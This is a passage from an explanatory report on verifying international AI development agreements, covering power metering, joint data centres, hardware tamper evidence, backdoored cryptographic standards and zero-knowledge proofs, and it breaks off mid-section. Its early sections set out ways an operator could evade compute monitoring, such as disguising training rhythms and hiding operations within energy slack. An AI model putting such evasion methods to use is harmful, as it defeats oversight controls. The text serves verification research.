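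A meter on the whole building would be easier to install and guard. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls rhythmically. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated data. They detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. An operator who varied the amount of work in each step could hide training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but a full day of metering still detected at least 87 percent of such runs. In small experiments, this disguise made training take nearly twice as much computation or more. The results are promising, but nobody has tested the method on measurements from a real data center, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would cause false alarms.

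It is much harder to tell from a meter how much computation took place. The energy that an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which A controls. Suppose honest work can cost anywhere from *r*<sub>low</sub> to *r*<sub>high</sub> per operation. A runs its *D* declared operations at the low cost, lets B assume the high one, and spends the difference on hidden operations that cost *r*<sub>hidden</sub> each:

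hidden operations = *D* × (*r*<sub>high</sub> − *r*<sub>low</sub>) ÷ *r*<sub>hidden</sub>

If each honest operation uses between 1 and 1.4 units of energy and each hidden one uses 0.8, A can hide 50 operations behind every 100 it declares, as long as its chips have time to run them. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) derives a fuller version of this calculation that includes cooling and other overheads, and applies it to measurements from Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, a meter alone could miss hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because A might run the hidden work in a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule that the researchers designed to fool the meter hid at least 41 percent.

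When they assumed that B could also rerun the declared work under tightly controlled conditions, the limit fell to 5.9 percent. This is good evidence for combining layers, since B can infer little about the amount of computation from power readings until it has an independent check on the declared part. But 5.9 percent of a 100,000-GPU cluster is still the equivalent of 5,900 GPUs.

### A data center under joint control

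Rerunning A's work requires a place where B can test A's data without reading it. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center, probably in a third country, that A and B would build, guard and monitor together. Nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed. A would supply the data behind the hashes, B would supply its tests, and the computers would release only the results. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if someone attacked the building.

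The computers in this building also need chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that both states would need confidence that no company in the chips' supply chain had planted a weakness, and that gaining that confidence might take years of collaboration. Processors with public designs are much slower than the best AI chips.

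Baker and colleagues offer a partial way around this. B would supply and operate the computers in an inner room, so it could trust their results. A would control the space around that room, search people as they left, block radio signals and inspect everything that went out over the cables. Even if B's computers had a back door, B would then have great difficulty getting A's secrets out. Each state would rely mainly on its own guards and equipment, which seems much easier to negotiate than a chip that both sides trust.

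In July 2025 Harack and colleagues estimated that states could design, build and install off-chip devices in perhaps several months of focused work, and that construction of a neutral data center could start immediately. Their estimate of a few years for the whole system depends on the data center, but they also say that it has security problems with no publicly known robust solution and might prove infeasible. The devices could easily be ready long before there is an acceptable place to check what they record.

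If the building proves workable, states could also move some of their ordinary AI work into it. A state that broke the agreement would then risk losing the chips it had placed there.

### Cost, hidden sites and intrusion

The cost of a full system is uncertain. States might need a sensor or tap for every AI chip to get precise measurements, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but less accurate. Baker and colleagues think off-chip checks are best suited to the early years of an agreement, before better algorithms make a small amount of undeclared computing more dangerous.

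None of these devices can help at a data center that B doesn't know about. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, examines whether monitoring the electricity grid could expose such sites in the United States, even if a developer spread its training over hundreds of small ones. A site with 16 H100s would draw about 26 kilowatts, including cooling, or as much as 20 homes. It would draw that power day and night, whereas most businesses use far less when they close. Only six of the 796 larger commercial buildings with measured data had a load that steady, so inspectors could visit the few that stood out.

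The method has worked on a similar problem. Illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia once stole power at some 4,000 sites, each using about as much as a 16-chip cluster. The utility BC Hydro compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the annual theft by more than 80 percent.

A careful developer would put the chips behind the meter of a large factory, where their power use wouldn't stand out. Parshall estimates that finding at least one site in a network of such sites would in many scenarios take about 30,000 inspections a year, about as many as the US workplace safety agency already carries out. There are fewer places to hide a larger site. Training a model with 10<sup>27</sup> operations at a single site within two years would take about 20,000 H100s, and only about 50 industrial sites in the country use enough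 power to mask them.

Parshall mainly considers private developers hiding from a government that can read their electricity meters. If A's government is hiding the site, it can falsify the utility's data or generate the power off the grid, which Parshall's analysis leaves out. Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid power a relatively easy way to conceal a site of any size. Grid data would therefore help states enforce an agreement at home, but B would have to find a secret government site by tracking chips from the factory, using spies, or hearing from someone who worked there.

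A also has reason to fear the devices themselves, since a network tap could be very effective for espionage or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same simple, open-source designs, oversee their manufacture and take random samples apart. A could also keep the devices off the internet and limit how much data they send. A tap is useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or A shares the keys, so A might have to weaken its protection against other spies.

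Military data centers are the hardest case, because A may not want B to know where they are. Harack and colleagues suggest putting the chips in sealed shipping containers. Both sides would inspect a container before A moved it to a secret location, and its sensors would then report through A's own network. They call the idea highly speculative, partly because the sensors could give the location away. B might set off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and work out the container's location from when its sensors registered the disturbance.

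## Whether a rival can trust the hardware

Checks outside the chip reduce the need to trust state A's processors, but they still depend on hardware. The sensors, seals and signing keys would spend years in buildings that A controls, so state B has to worry that A will break into the devices. B also has to worry that whoever designed or built them left a way in.

### Can a device hold out against its owner?

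How secure a device needs to be depends on who might attack it. Ansari divides the likely attackers into three tiers:

| Attacker | Likely methods | What the hardware has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding fees or reporting rules | Mostly software, such as altered firmware or disguised workloads | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| Well-funded private groups in permissive countries | Physical attacks on selected chips, using equipment that anyone can buy | Make cheating cost more than complying |
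| States | Specialised laboratories that can take chips apart, and sabotage of the supply chain | Make sure that an attack leaves evidence |

In principle, signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can already stop much of the commercial cheating, but they offer much less protection against a state with a laboratory. Ansari finds it implausible, though, that a state would alter thousands of chips one at a time. A back door added during design or manufacture is a more serious danger because it could affect a whole production run.

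A bank safe is tamper-resistant because it makes a burglar's work slow and expensive. The seal on a medicine bottle is tamper-evident because anyone can break it, but the next person to pick up the bottle will notice. Ansari thinks hardware can rely on tamper resistance against companies and private groups, but should aim for tamper evidence against states.

Chip makers didn't design today's AI hardware for either purpose. Ansari cites a RAND report that found that the security features of Nvidia's H100 were meant for customers sharing a cloud service and do not protect the GPU itself from physical attack. In 2025, academic researchers with physical access and cheap equipment undermined the attestation provided by several generations of commercial server processors.

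Intel (2025) responded that its memory encryption does not cover such attacks, and that it had said so in 2021. It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, but said a feature of some newer processors could help against some of the attacks. Intel kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its announcement about later research on more recent chips.

Intel's position is reasonable for ordinary cloud customers. The cloud provider guards the building, and it would probably lose a lot of business if customers caught it attacking its own servers. Intel advises anyone who relies on attestation to find out how well the machines are physically protected, and says owners can show which machines they control. This advice would not reassure B, because the government it suspects controls the machines.

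A product can therefore fully meet a commercial standard and still be vulnerable to the attack that matters most to B, in which the owner extracts the signing key and can then forge any report. A standard between rivals would have to treat the owner as a possible attacker and require protection for the whole device, not only the key store that FIPS 140-3 covers.

### Is tamper evidence enough?

Ansari argues that a rival could trust the hardware, and takes nuclear safeguards as the model. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can't physically prevent a state from misusing its own nuclear material, but IAEA inspectors try to make sure misuse leaves evidence they can find. In the same way, a state might succeed in opening a chip, but its rival's inspectors would later find the damage and the rival could retaliate.

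This argument works well when A needs to open many chips. Suppose A has opened 1,000 of its 100,000 chips. As with rerunning samples of A's work, 300 random inspections a month would give B a 95 percent chance of picking at least one opened chip in the first month. A large training run usually takes longer than that, so B would probably find out before A finished.

But A may not need many chips. Aarne and Petrie point out that secretly training a frontier model would take many compromised devices, while breaking rules on fine-tuning or using a model might take only a few. Copying a powerful model out of the monitored system might take only one. With the same monthly inspections, B would have a 3 percent chance of picking an opened chip if A had opened 10, and a 0.3 percent chance if A had opened only one.

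The comparison with nuclear safeguards is weakest when a model is stolen. A state that diverts uranium usually has to do more work to build a bomb, which gives other states some time to respond. A stolen copy of a model is ready to use on any suitable unmonitored chips, and an inspector who finds a broken seal a month later can't get it back.

Inspectors also need to know which chips exist and who has them. A could open a chip, take what it wanted, then report the chip as broken and throw it away. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose a register of devices, with several supporting rules:

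- Owners send failed devices to a trusted facility, which destroys them.
- Each device logs when it was on and off, and the owner has to explain the gaps.
- Tamper-resistant cameras watch the racks without revealing what the machines are computing.
- Devices report at least their approximate location.

The two researchers say that states could do without a register only if every device were perfectly tamper-proof, the hardware could always block violations, and nobody worried about chips outside the system. They think these conditions are very unlikely to hold when states first rely on such devices.

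Tamper evidence with random inspections is therefore probably enough for an agreement that limits large training runs, if the seals work. It is not enough to keep a particular model from leaking. An agreement that uses chips to block forbidden work would also need strong tamper resistance.

States could test the seals in a blind trial. Each side would give the other's best laboratories a few hundred devices and several months to extract keys from some of them and hide the damage. Inspectors would then try to pick out the opened devices from a mixed batch. The trial would measure the cost of breaking into each device and the share of opened devices that inspectors miss. If inspectors missed nine out of ten opened devices, B's 95 percent chance of catching A in the first month would fall to 26 percent.

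A successful attack in the trial would be more informative than a failed one, because a state laboratory that knew how to open a device without leaving marks would have good reason to fail on purpose and save the method for later. Aarne and Petrie suggest also giving randomly chosen devices to independent security researchers, who would have more to gain from publishing a successful attack.

### Three routes to a design both sides trust

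Even a perfect seal wouldn't help B if the designers had left a weakness inside. Aarne and Petrie describe three ways for rivals to agree on a design.

States could start with **an existing design** and examine it together. This is probably the quickest and cheapest option, since companies already make security modules and tamper-resistant cases. But commercial designs face weaker attackers than states do, and a maker's security functions may be too entangled with its other proprietary systems for competitors to copy. Open-source projects such as Caliptra avoid much of this second problem, and although they usually have little money, governments could easily fund them. The finished design could still contain a flaw too subtle for reviewers to find.

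A joint design would deal with that worry more directly. Engineers from each side would have to justify every choice to people who distrust them, and anyone who insisted on an odd feature without a good reason would attract suspicion. The engineers could also plan for attacks by states from the start. But the process would be slow, because rivals would have to agree on thousands of details before anyone could build a chip.

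If the two blocs can't work together, they could use redundant parts, with each bloc supplying a security processor built to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A back door in one processor would then be of little use unless the other had the same one. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device too, as long as they didn't expect the blocs to collude.

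Redundancy has its own problems. Aarne and Petrie give the example of security overhead rising from 5 to 10 percent of the cost of a chip, which they don't consider prohibitive. The part that compares the two outputs also needs an enclosure that both sides trust, perhaps one bloc's case inside the other's. A harder problem is that either bloc could lock the other's chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer on purpose. Requiring the two processors to agree protects B against false reports, but it could also give A the kill switch that China said it feared in the H20.

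In another version, each bloc would build the enclosures that the other had to keep closed around its chips. Each would then want to make its enclosures as strong as possible. Aarne and Petrie like this idea for enclosures but not for the processors inside them, because a deliberate flaw in a processor could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

They expect states to start with a "better-than-nothing" interim standard and later combine the routes. Reviewers can often check firmware and circuit logic after the fact, sometimes with mathematical proofs, so existing designs may be good enough for those parts. Physical protection is a less mature science and much harder to verify, so the enclosure is the best candidate for a joint design. This division seems sensible, and it would limit the slowest negotiations to the enclosure.

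### The random number generator nobody could clear

The United States has already published a security standard with a suspected back door. Computers make encryption keys from random numbers. They usually get these numbers from a formula that expands a short secret seed into a long sequence, and anyone who can predict the sequence can work out the keys.

In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four such formulas, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had supplied. It uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on the curve by a whole number gives another point, and this is easy to do but infeasible to reverse. If *s* is the generator's current secret, each round works roughly like this:

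1. The generator computes *sQ* and outputs most of the result.
2. It computes *sP* and uses the result as its next secret.

Whoever chose the points could have picked a secret number *d* and set *P* = *dQ*. In that case,

*d* × (*sQ*) = *s* × (*dQ*) = *sP*.

Anyone who knows *d* can therefore use the generator's output to calculate its next secret and predict all later output. Such a number exists for any choice of points, so nobody can tell by studying *P* and *Q* whether the person who chose them knows *d*.

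Researchers discovered the possible back door in 2005, before NIST published the standard. In 2006, others found that the generator's output was slightly biased. Discarding more of each output would have fixed the bias and made the back door impractical to use, but the NSA said the fix was unnecessary and NIST accepted that. Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, said in a 2015 presentation, *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, that the agency relied on the NSA for expertise it lacked.

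NIST did add a method for choosing new points and proving that nobody knows *d*, but Kelsey says it seems never to have been used. Makers who wanted NIST to validate their products had to include the NSA's original points, and more than 50 validated modules contained the generator. A laboratory that tests whether a product follows a standard won't catch a flaw in the standard itself, so a product with that flaw can still be certified.

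In September 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had planted the back door. NIST told people to stop using the generator, and NIST (2014) removed it from the draft revision of the standard, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. FedScoop's *NIST ups transparency in new crypto standards* reports that somebody also exploited the back door to manipulate firewalls made by Juniper Networks. A government that plants a weakness in a shared standard can't be sure nobody else will use it.

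*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), from NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, gives the fullest account of what went wrong. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who wrote one of its expert assessments, thought it highly likely that the NSA had created a back door. He reported that NIST had asked whether it thought there was a back door, when it should have asked whether to include an algorithm that *could* have one. B should ask the second question about a chip, because it will rarely be able to prove that a back door exists but can refuse a design that leaves room for one.

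The NSA has also strengthened standards, and Felten notes that it improved part of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the 1970s. But it argued for cutting the DES key from 64 bits to 56, which made the key 256 times easier to guess, and Felten knew of no technical reason for the cut. Without an explanation for each change, an outsider would have had trouble telling which one strengthened the standard.

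### Twenty-six years of doubt about a timestamp

A second case began with similar suspicions but ended very differently. In 2000 NIST recommended a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, and these curves now help secure much of the web. The NSA had generated many of them by running a "seed" number through a hash function and using the result to set the curve's shape. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, noted in 2023 that the curves were described as generated "verifiably at random". Although anyone could verify that a seed produced its curve, nobody could say where the seed came from.

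Felten explained how the NSA could have exploited this. If it secretly knew that one curve in a million was weak, it could have tried about a million seeds until it found one that led to a weak curve, then given that seed to NIST. He had no evidence that this had happened, but he couldn't rule it out.

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) showed in October that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda reproduced the result with his own program in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). Until then, the usual story was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had made the seeds from a joke phrase, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and later forgotten the exact words.

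The discovery greatly limits how much cheating was possible. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. Even if the NSA could have picked any of those seconds, and any of the first 16 suitable curves that each one produced, it had only

63 million × 16 ≈ 1 billion ≈ 2<sup>30</sup>

choices. The most worrying method that cryptographers had suggested needed about 2<sup>70</sup>, or roughly a trillion times as many.

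Valsorda concludes that this was too little freedom to plant a back door. That is probably right, although a billion choices would have been plenty if one curve in a million were weak, as in Felten's example. The better argument against such a common weakness is that outside researchers have studied these curves for more than 25 years without finding it. A small puzzle is that nobody knows why NIST published only about half of the acceptable seeds the generator produced.

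Most experts already trusted the curves, according to Anthropic, but Valsorda thinks the speculation damaged confidence in sound cryptography. The NSA could have prevented the speculation by publishing the timestamps and a few lines of code in 2000. By the time people started asking, those involved had forgotten what they had done.

### Justify every choice

Both cases suggest that a shared hardware standard should give a reason for every design choice, recorded when the choice is made. When a number has to be arbitrary, the designers should generate it in public, as Felten recommended for NIST's curves. Two rival states could generate it with the joint procedure proposed for the network gateway, in which neither side can steer the result.

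NIST has moved in this direction. Kelsey said in 2015 that NIST would name all NSA co-authors, identify the NSA's contributions and publicly answer comments from the public, and NIST completed its revised procedures in 2016. But Kelsey also warned that better procedures would mostly not be enough without more independent expertise. NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves when it accepted Dual_EC_DRBG. B would need its own chip designers and cryptographers to judge A's reasons, and a smaller country might have to borrow them from an ally.

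Written reasons would also have helped in the H20 dispute. Nvidia's denial gave Chinese engineers little to examine, but a published security design that explained each feature would have let them argue about specifics. It wouldn't have settled the dispute, because a saboteur can invent a plausible reason for a bad design choice.

A trial with planted flaws would show how much protection this kind of review gives. Experts from each bloc would secretly add weaknesses to copies of a design, each with a plausible justification, and the other bloc's reviewers would look for them. If the reviewers found nearly all the weaknesses, states could reasonably rely on existing designs after a joint review. If they missed many, the case for redundant parts would be much stronger.

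### Does the chip match the design?

B can read every line of a published design and still receive a chip that contains something else. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body, the main member states, or both should oversee production from the factory to the buyer:

1. The factory's machines are locked to the approved design, and an international representative has to authorise any change.
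2. Cameras and staff from each major bloc watch the site. The factory checks its employees' backgrounds for links to intelligence agencies.
3. Chips go to randomly assigned testing facilities, which the manufacturer does not run.
4. Devices travel between sites in tamper-evident packaging.
5. Inspectors take a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. They test how the devices behave, check that tampering disables them, and compare detailed images of the chips with the design.
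6. Each customer receives a random selection of devices, so that a saboteur can't arrange to buy the altered ones.

If inspectors sample one in every 1,000 devices, they have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one altered device when 1,000 have been altered, but only about a 10 percent chance when 100 have. Aarne and Petrie would let inspectors save money by imaging only some of the sample. If inspectors imaged one in ten of the sampled devices, their chance of imaging at least one of 1,000 altered devices would also be about 10 percent.

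Sampling is therefore best at catching the attack that worries Ansari most, in which a state corrupts a whole production run. Every chip in the sample would then contain the back door, and inspectors would only have to recognise it. A handful of altered chips would probably escape the sample, but the saboteur would still have to get them past the other checks and into the right data center. Aarne and Petrie conclude that even an imperfect version of this system would probably make the factory a harder target than the finished devices. That seems fair for a new, purpose-built chip, but the system would not cover the millions of AI chips already made without it.

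The calculation also assumes that inspectors can recognise an altered chip when they examine one. Aarne and Petrie want to make a first batch under full oversight and pay authorised teams, including intelligence agencies, to try to corrupt it. If the imaging laboratories identified the altered chips reliably, states could choose a sample size and know roughly how much protection it gave them. If the laboratories missed them, larger samples would help very little, and B would have a strong reason to insist on a second processor from a factory it trusts.

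## Whether standards can be shared without exposing sensitive details

Almost everything that would help state B trust state A's hardware requires A to show B something. B's reviewers want to read the design, its laboratories want sample chips, and both want A's engineers to explain their choices. A has commercial secrets to protect, and it doesn't want to give a rival a map of its chips' weak points. But a security standard has several parts, and most of them do little harm in a rival's hands:

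| Part | Example | Who could see it | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The chip refuses firmware older than the version it has. | Everyone | States can't agree to rules they haven't read, and an attacker gains little from knowing a chip's goals. |
| Interfaces | The order and format of SPDM messages | Everyone | B needs them to build its own verifier. |
| Test methods | Scripts that send a chip bad requests; settings for physical attacks | Everyone for the scripts, reviewers for attack settings that nearly worked | Passing the scripts takes a chip that behaves correctly, but attack settings save the next attacker months of work. |
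| Reference values | Hashes of approved firmware | Everyone | B needs them for every check, and a hash doesn't reveal the firmware. |
| Implementation | Source code and circuit designs | Everyone for the root of trust, reviewers for other security code | All trust in the reports depends on the root of trust. The rest may contain trade secrets. |
| Keys | The maker's signing key; each chip's device secret | Everyone for public keys, nobody for private ones | Anyone with a private key can forge reports. |
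| Known flaws | A bug that lets altered firmware run | The people fixing it, then everyone | Publishing too early arms attackers, and never publishing misleads B. |

Writing a narrower shared standard requires participants to reveal less. CHIPS Alliance kept the scope of its open root of trust, Caliptra, very small, partly so that competing companies could agree on it and publish it.

Known flaws are the hardest part to share. DMTF, which maintains SPDM, gives manufacturers time to apply a fix before it publishes a flaw, usually allowing more time for hardware and firmware because they take longer to update. OpenPRoT, an open firmware project, alerts registered product makers during the waiting period. This works when everyone who gets the early warning wants the flaw fixed. B would need the warning too, because it relies on the chip's reports, but B might also want to attack the same chips.

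### Open designs and secret keys

Cryptographers expect a sound security design to stay safe when an opponent knows everything about it except the key. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, set out this principle for military ciphers in 1883. Too many people know a design for it to stay secret for long, and a leaked key may take seconds to replace rather than the years a leaked design can take.

Caliptra's public documentation explains a security mechanism without revealing the secret it relies on. CHIPS Alliance describes how a stored hash of a secret token controls who can unlock a chip for debugging during manufacture. Anyone can read how the lock works, but nobody can feasibly recover a long random token from its hash.

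The principle is harder to apply when the attacker has the device. A spy who intercepts a coded message usually doesn't have the key, but a chip in A's data center contains its own key. Physical defenses also tend to make attacks unreliable rather than impossible. In a fault-injection attack, for example, someone disturbs a chip's power supply at a precise moment so that the chip skips an instruction, such as a signature check. Caliptra's developers added random delays to make that moment hard to find.

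*Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023), a review by the security company NCC Group, found a gap in this defense. In one place the chip checked a value twice with no random delay in between, so an attacker who could skip the first check could skip the second a fixed time later. Anyone could work out that interval from the published code. But the reviewers also found the mistake by reading that code, and the developers fixed it.

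Hiding the code would probably have delayed a state attacker without stopping it. The reviewers point out that physical attackers often have a device for a long time and can keep trying until they succeed. A state that owns thousands of chips can also take some apart to see how they work.

Designers can sometimes make public how a physical check works while keeping one part of it secret, something like a key. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) gives the full circuit of a device for checking nuclear warheads. The warhead's owner puts a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the neutron beam. Inspectors know how the device works, but without the thickness they can't calculate the warhead's properties from the readings.

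### What rivals risk by working together

Writing a standard jointly is riskier than reading a published one, because engineers from rival states have to work side by side. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four risks:

- The work could advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide, since some safety techniques also make models more capable.
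- It could help a rival catch up with the leading country.
- It could expose other national secrets. A joint study of AI cyberattacks, for example, might require details of each country's own digital infrastructure.
- It could give one side a chance to do harm, perhaps by hiding a back door in software that both will use.

One paper compares four areas of cooperation and judges verification mechanisms and written protocols less risky than shared infrastructure and model evaluations. Verification mostly confirms claims that one side has already made. Confirming a side's statement that its model used a particular dataset reveals much less than working out from scratch which data went into the model, which could expose a secret. States can also agree in advance on how much a check will show. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, allowed surveillance flights only with certified sensors of a set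 resolution.

Protocols mainly record what both sides already know, and writing them doesn't require access to the other side's AI systems. A shared computing cluster, by contrast, could be used to train harmful models. Evaluations can also reveal useful techniques, because the methods that draw out a model's best performance in a test can improve a rival's models too.

Chip attestation belongs to one of the safer areas, but it isn't an especially safe example. Bucknall and colleagues accept that designing hardware checks may require deep knowledge of existing chips, and that inspectors in a data center might notice its other security systems. A partner could also plant a "verification backdoor" and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying large rewards to people who find flaws.

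The paper acknowledges that governments and companies use standards bodies to promote their own interests, but says the most influential bodies still work well. None of its 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, and experts in Beijing might rank the risks differently. Still, its advice to share high-level security protocols without discussing vulnerabilities seems sensible for either side.

### Confidential reviews with a public summary

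Cloud companies faced a commercial version of this problem. They wanted proof that the firmware in the devices they bought was secure, but an audit for one customer did nothing for the others. Bryankel (2023), in *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*, a Microsoft post, explains that Microsoft and Google worked with the Open Compute Project (OCP) on a shared process, S.A.F.E., so that one review could serve every customer. It works like this:

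1. The device maker hires a reviewer that OCP has approved, and they agree on what the review will cover.
2. The maker hands over source code, design documents and circuit diagrams. If the review includes physical tests, it also supplies sample devices.
3. The reviewer looks for flaws, mostly by reading the code. Scope 1 covers the code and architecture, Scope 2 adds the boundaries between components, and Scope 3 adds physical attacks.
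4. The maker fixes what it can, and the reviewer tests the fixes.
5. The maker receives a detailed report, which usually stays confidential.
6. If the maker asks for it, the reviewer signs a machine-readable short-form report, which goes into a public archive.

Under the Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), a reviewer can't be controlled by a company it audits or affiliated with a firm that sells software exploits. The Open Compute Project chooses reviewers largely on the quality of their sample reports and puts new ones on probation for a year.

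The short form lists the maker, the device, the scope of the review, the hash that identifies the firmware, and any vulnerabilities, each with a severity score and a brief summary. When a chip reports its firmware hash during attestation, B can look up the signed review of that exact firmware.

But a short-form report does not mean that a product passed. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) stress in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* that S.A.F.E. reviews have no pass or fail result. Keysight, another approved reviewer, expects to find flaws in every product.

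The Caliptra review shows what a short form leaves out, because NCC Group also published the full report. In August and September 2023, two consultants spent 30 person-days on the code. They made 26 findings, none critical and two of high severity. One of the two concerned a circuit that Caliptra shared with the rest of the chip. The rest of the chip could interfere with this circuit at the right moment and make Caliptra verify a clean firmware image but run a malicious one.

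S.A.F.E. requires the detailed report to state the reviewers' effort, their methods and the limits of their work, but it doesn't require any of this in the short form. For Caliptra, B would want to know that:

- the code contained hundreds of blocks in which the programming language's usual memory protections were switched off, and the reviewers didn't have time to examine them all;
- they had to work from an outdated specification for one component, because the latest draft was private to members of the Trusted Computing Group;
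- they considered the defenses against fault injection incomplete and recommended adding hardware sensors.

The maker also decides whether to publish. It can withhold serious findings, or the whole report, typically for up to 90 days, while it prepares a fix. If it fixes every flaw before publishing, the short form may list no issues.

### Pass-or-fail checks from nuclear arms control

Nuclear inspectors need to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how to build one. Yan and Glaser describe two methods in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*.

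In the attribute method, inspectors check an object against agreed thresholds. In 2009, Russian scientists showed a joint US and Russian audience a system that tested whether an object contained plutonium, whether there was more than 2 kg of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1.

In the template method, inspectors compare the object's radiation "fingerprint" with that of a reference warhead, which they might pick at random from deployed missiles. Experts generally consider this method harder to cheat. It doesn't require anyone to state the warhead's mass, but a secret fingerprint has to be stored between inspections. According to *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020), the best-known American system uses a fingerprint of only 16 numbers.

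Both methods need an information barrier, a device that examines the secret measurements and shows inspectors only an agreed answer, such as pass or fail. An AI version of the attribute method could report whether a training run used fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The template method could compare detailed images of a chip with those of a reference chip and report only whether they matched.

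Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that attributes chosen to describe real warheads may themselves be sensitive. Repeated questions are a bigger danger. If B could pick a new threshold for each question, it could halve the range of possible sizes for A's training run each time, and ten answers would leave 1/1,024 of the original range. States should therefore fix the thresholds and the number of questions before the first inspection.

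A also worries that the barrier itself will leak the measurements through a hidden channel, while B worries that a hidden function will make it pass fakes. Kowitt and colleagues explain that a digital barrier is likely to contain chips with millions of parts too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. They therefore built theirs from about 500 ordinary electrical components, each large enough to test individually. Only 15 of them carry the sensitive signal, and a row of lights shows the final count. In trials, the device distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium.

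They acknowledge that someone could still swap in a malicious component, and they did not work out how to certify the detector and cables. The approach also has limited use for AI. A device that only compares two hashes could be fairly simple, but a barrier that reruns part of a training job needs the kind of complex chip that B can't easily inspect. States could at least practice on something harmless. Britain and Norway developed their barrier with a mock bomb containing two ordinary radiation sources, and A and B could start with an obsolete chip and a public model.

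### Proofs that hide the data

Researchers at Princeton proposed a way to avoid measuring the secret. Suppose a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons through at one spot and 650 at another. A secretly preloads the detectors with counts of 700 and 350, so both should read 1,000 after the test. B sees the same number everywhere and learns nothing about the warhead, but a fake that let 400 neutrons through at the first spot would give a reading of 1,100 there. A could cheat by choosing preloads to suit a fake, so B has to decide at random which detectors go behind the object under test and which go behind a warhead it already trusts.

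Zero-knowledge proofs let one party convince another that, for example, a model with a certain hash produced a certain answer, without revealing the model. Cryptographic methods that need less computation reveal more.

A commitment, such as a hash of data with random padding, reveals almost nothing until the party that made it opens it, but then the other party sees whatever was inside. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports committing to one run of a 7-billion-parameter model in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zero-knowledge proof with an older system. But to check a sample, the verifier has to see the weights involved, so a verifier who checked enough samples would gradually collect the model.

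A mathematical proof that a computation was done correctly can still leak data. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, took 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove that a 32-billion-parameter model had processed 4,096 tokens correctly. The proof confirms every step but leaks a little information. About 20,000 proofs would reveal secret weights, so Solberg recommends the system for models whose weights are already public.

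FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the model's weights. According to Solberg, it handles a model with about 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion. Earlier proof systems for language models had reached only about 13 billion parameters. By default, though, each FlashProve proof checks only one token of output.

The proofs still require a lot of computation. Solberg's take 41 to 50 times as long as the original computation, so proving everything a 100,000-GPU cluster did would take more than 4 million GPUs. Proving a random thousandth of the work would add only about 4 to 5 percent. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites a figure for FlashProve of 71 to 93 times the time a normal server takes to process the same input.

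Both systems also prove the work of a modified model, which is converted to whole numbers because the rounded decimals AI chips normally use are awkward to prove things about. Solberg's version and the original had the same most likely next token in 86.3 percent of positions. B would therefore have a valid proof about a slightly different model, unless A agreed to run the whole-number version for its customers.

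Song's alternative checks random samples of what the server actually computed and allows for normal rounding. At its default setting, however, a provider could skip almost half the computation and still pass. Reducing that share to a tenth requires about 6.6 times the resources per proof. Song also points out that if an honest server sometimes fails to produce a proof because of the hidden numbers inside the model, an observer can learn about those numbers from the pattern of failures.

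Proofs of training are further behind. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion parameters. At the largest size, proving a 512-token sample took 130.6 seconds, not counting the time needed to commit to the weights. At that rate, proving a trillion tokens one sample at a time would take about 8,000 years, and frontier developers train on many trillions. States could split the work across many machines or prove only some of the samples, but they couldn't expect a complete proof of a frontier training run soon.

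For a chip standard, A and B mostly need ordinary hashes and signatures. Zero-knowledge proofs would be more useful for later claims about what A's models and training runs did.

### A package that A could give B

Suppose a company in A has built attestation into a new AI chip, and A wants B to rely on the chip's reports. A could offer the following:

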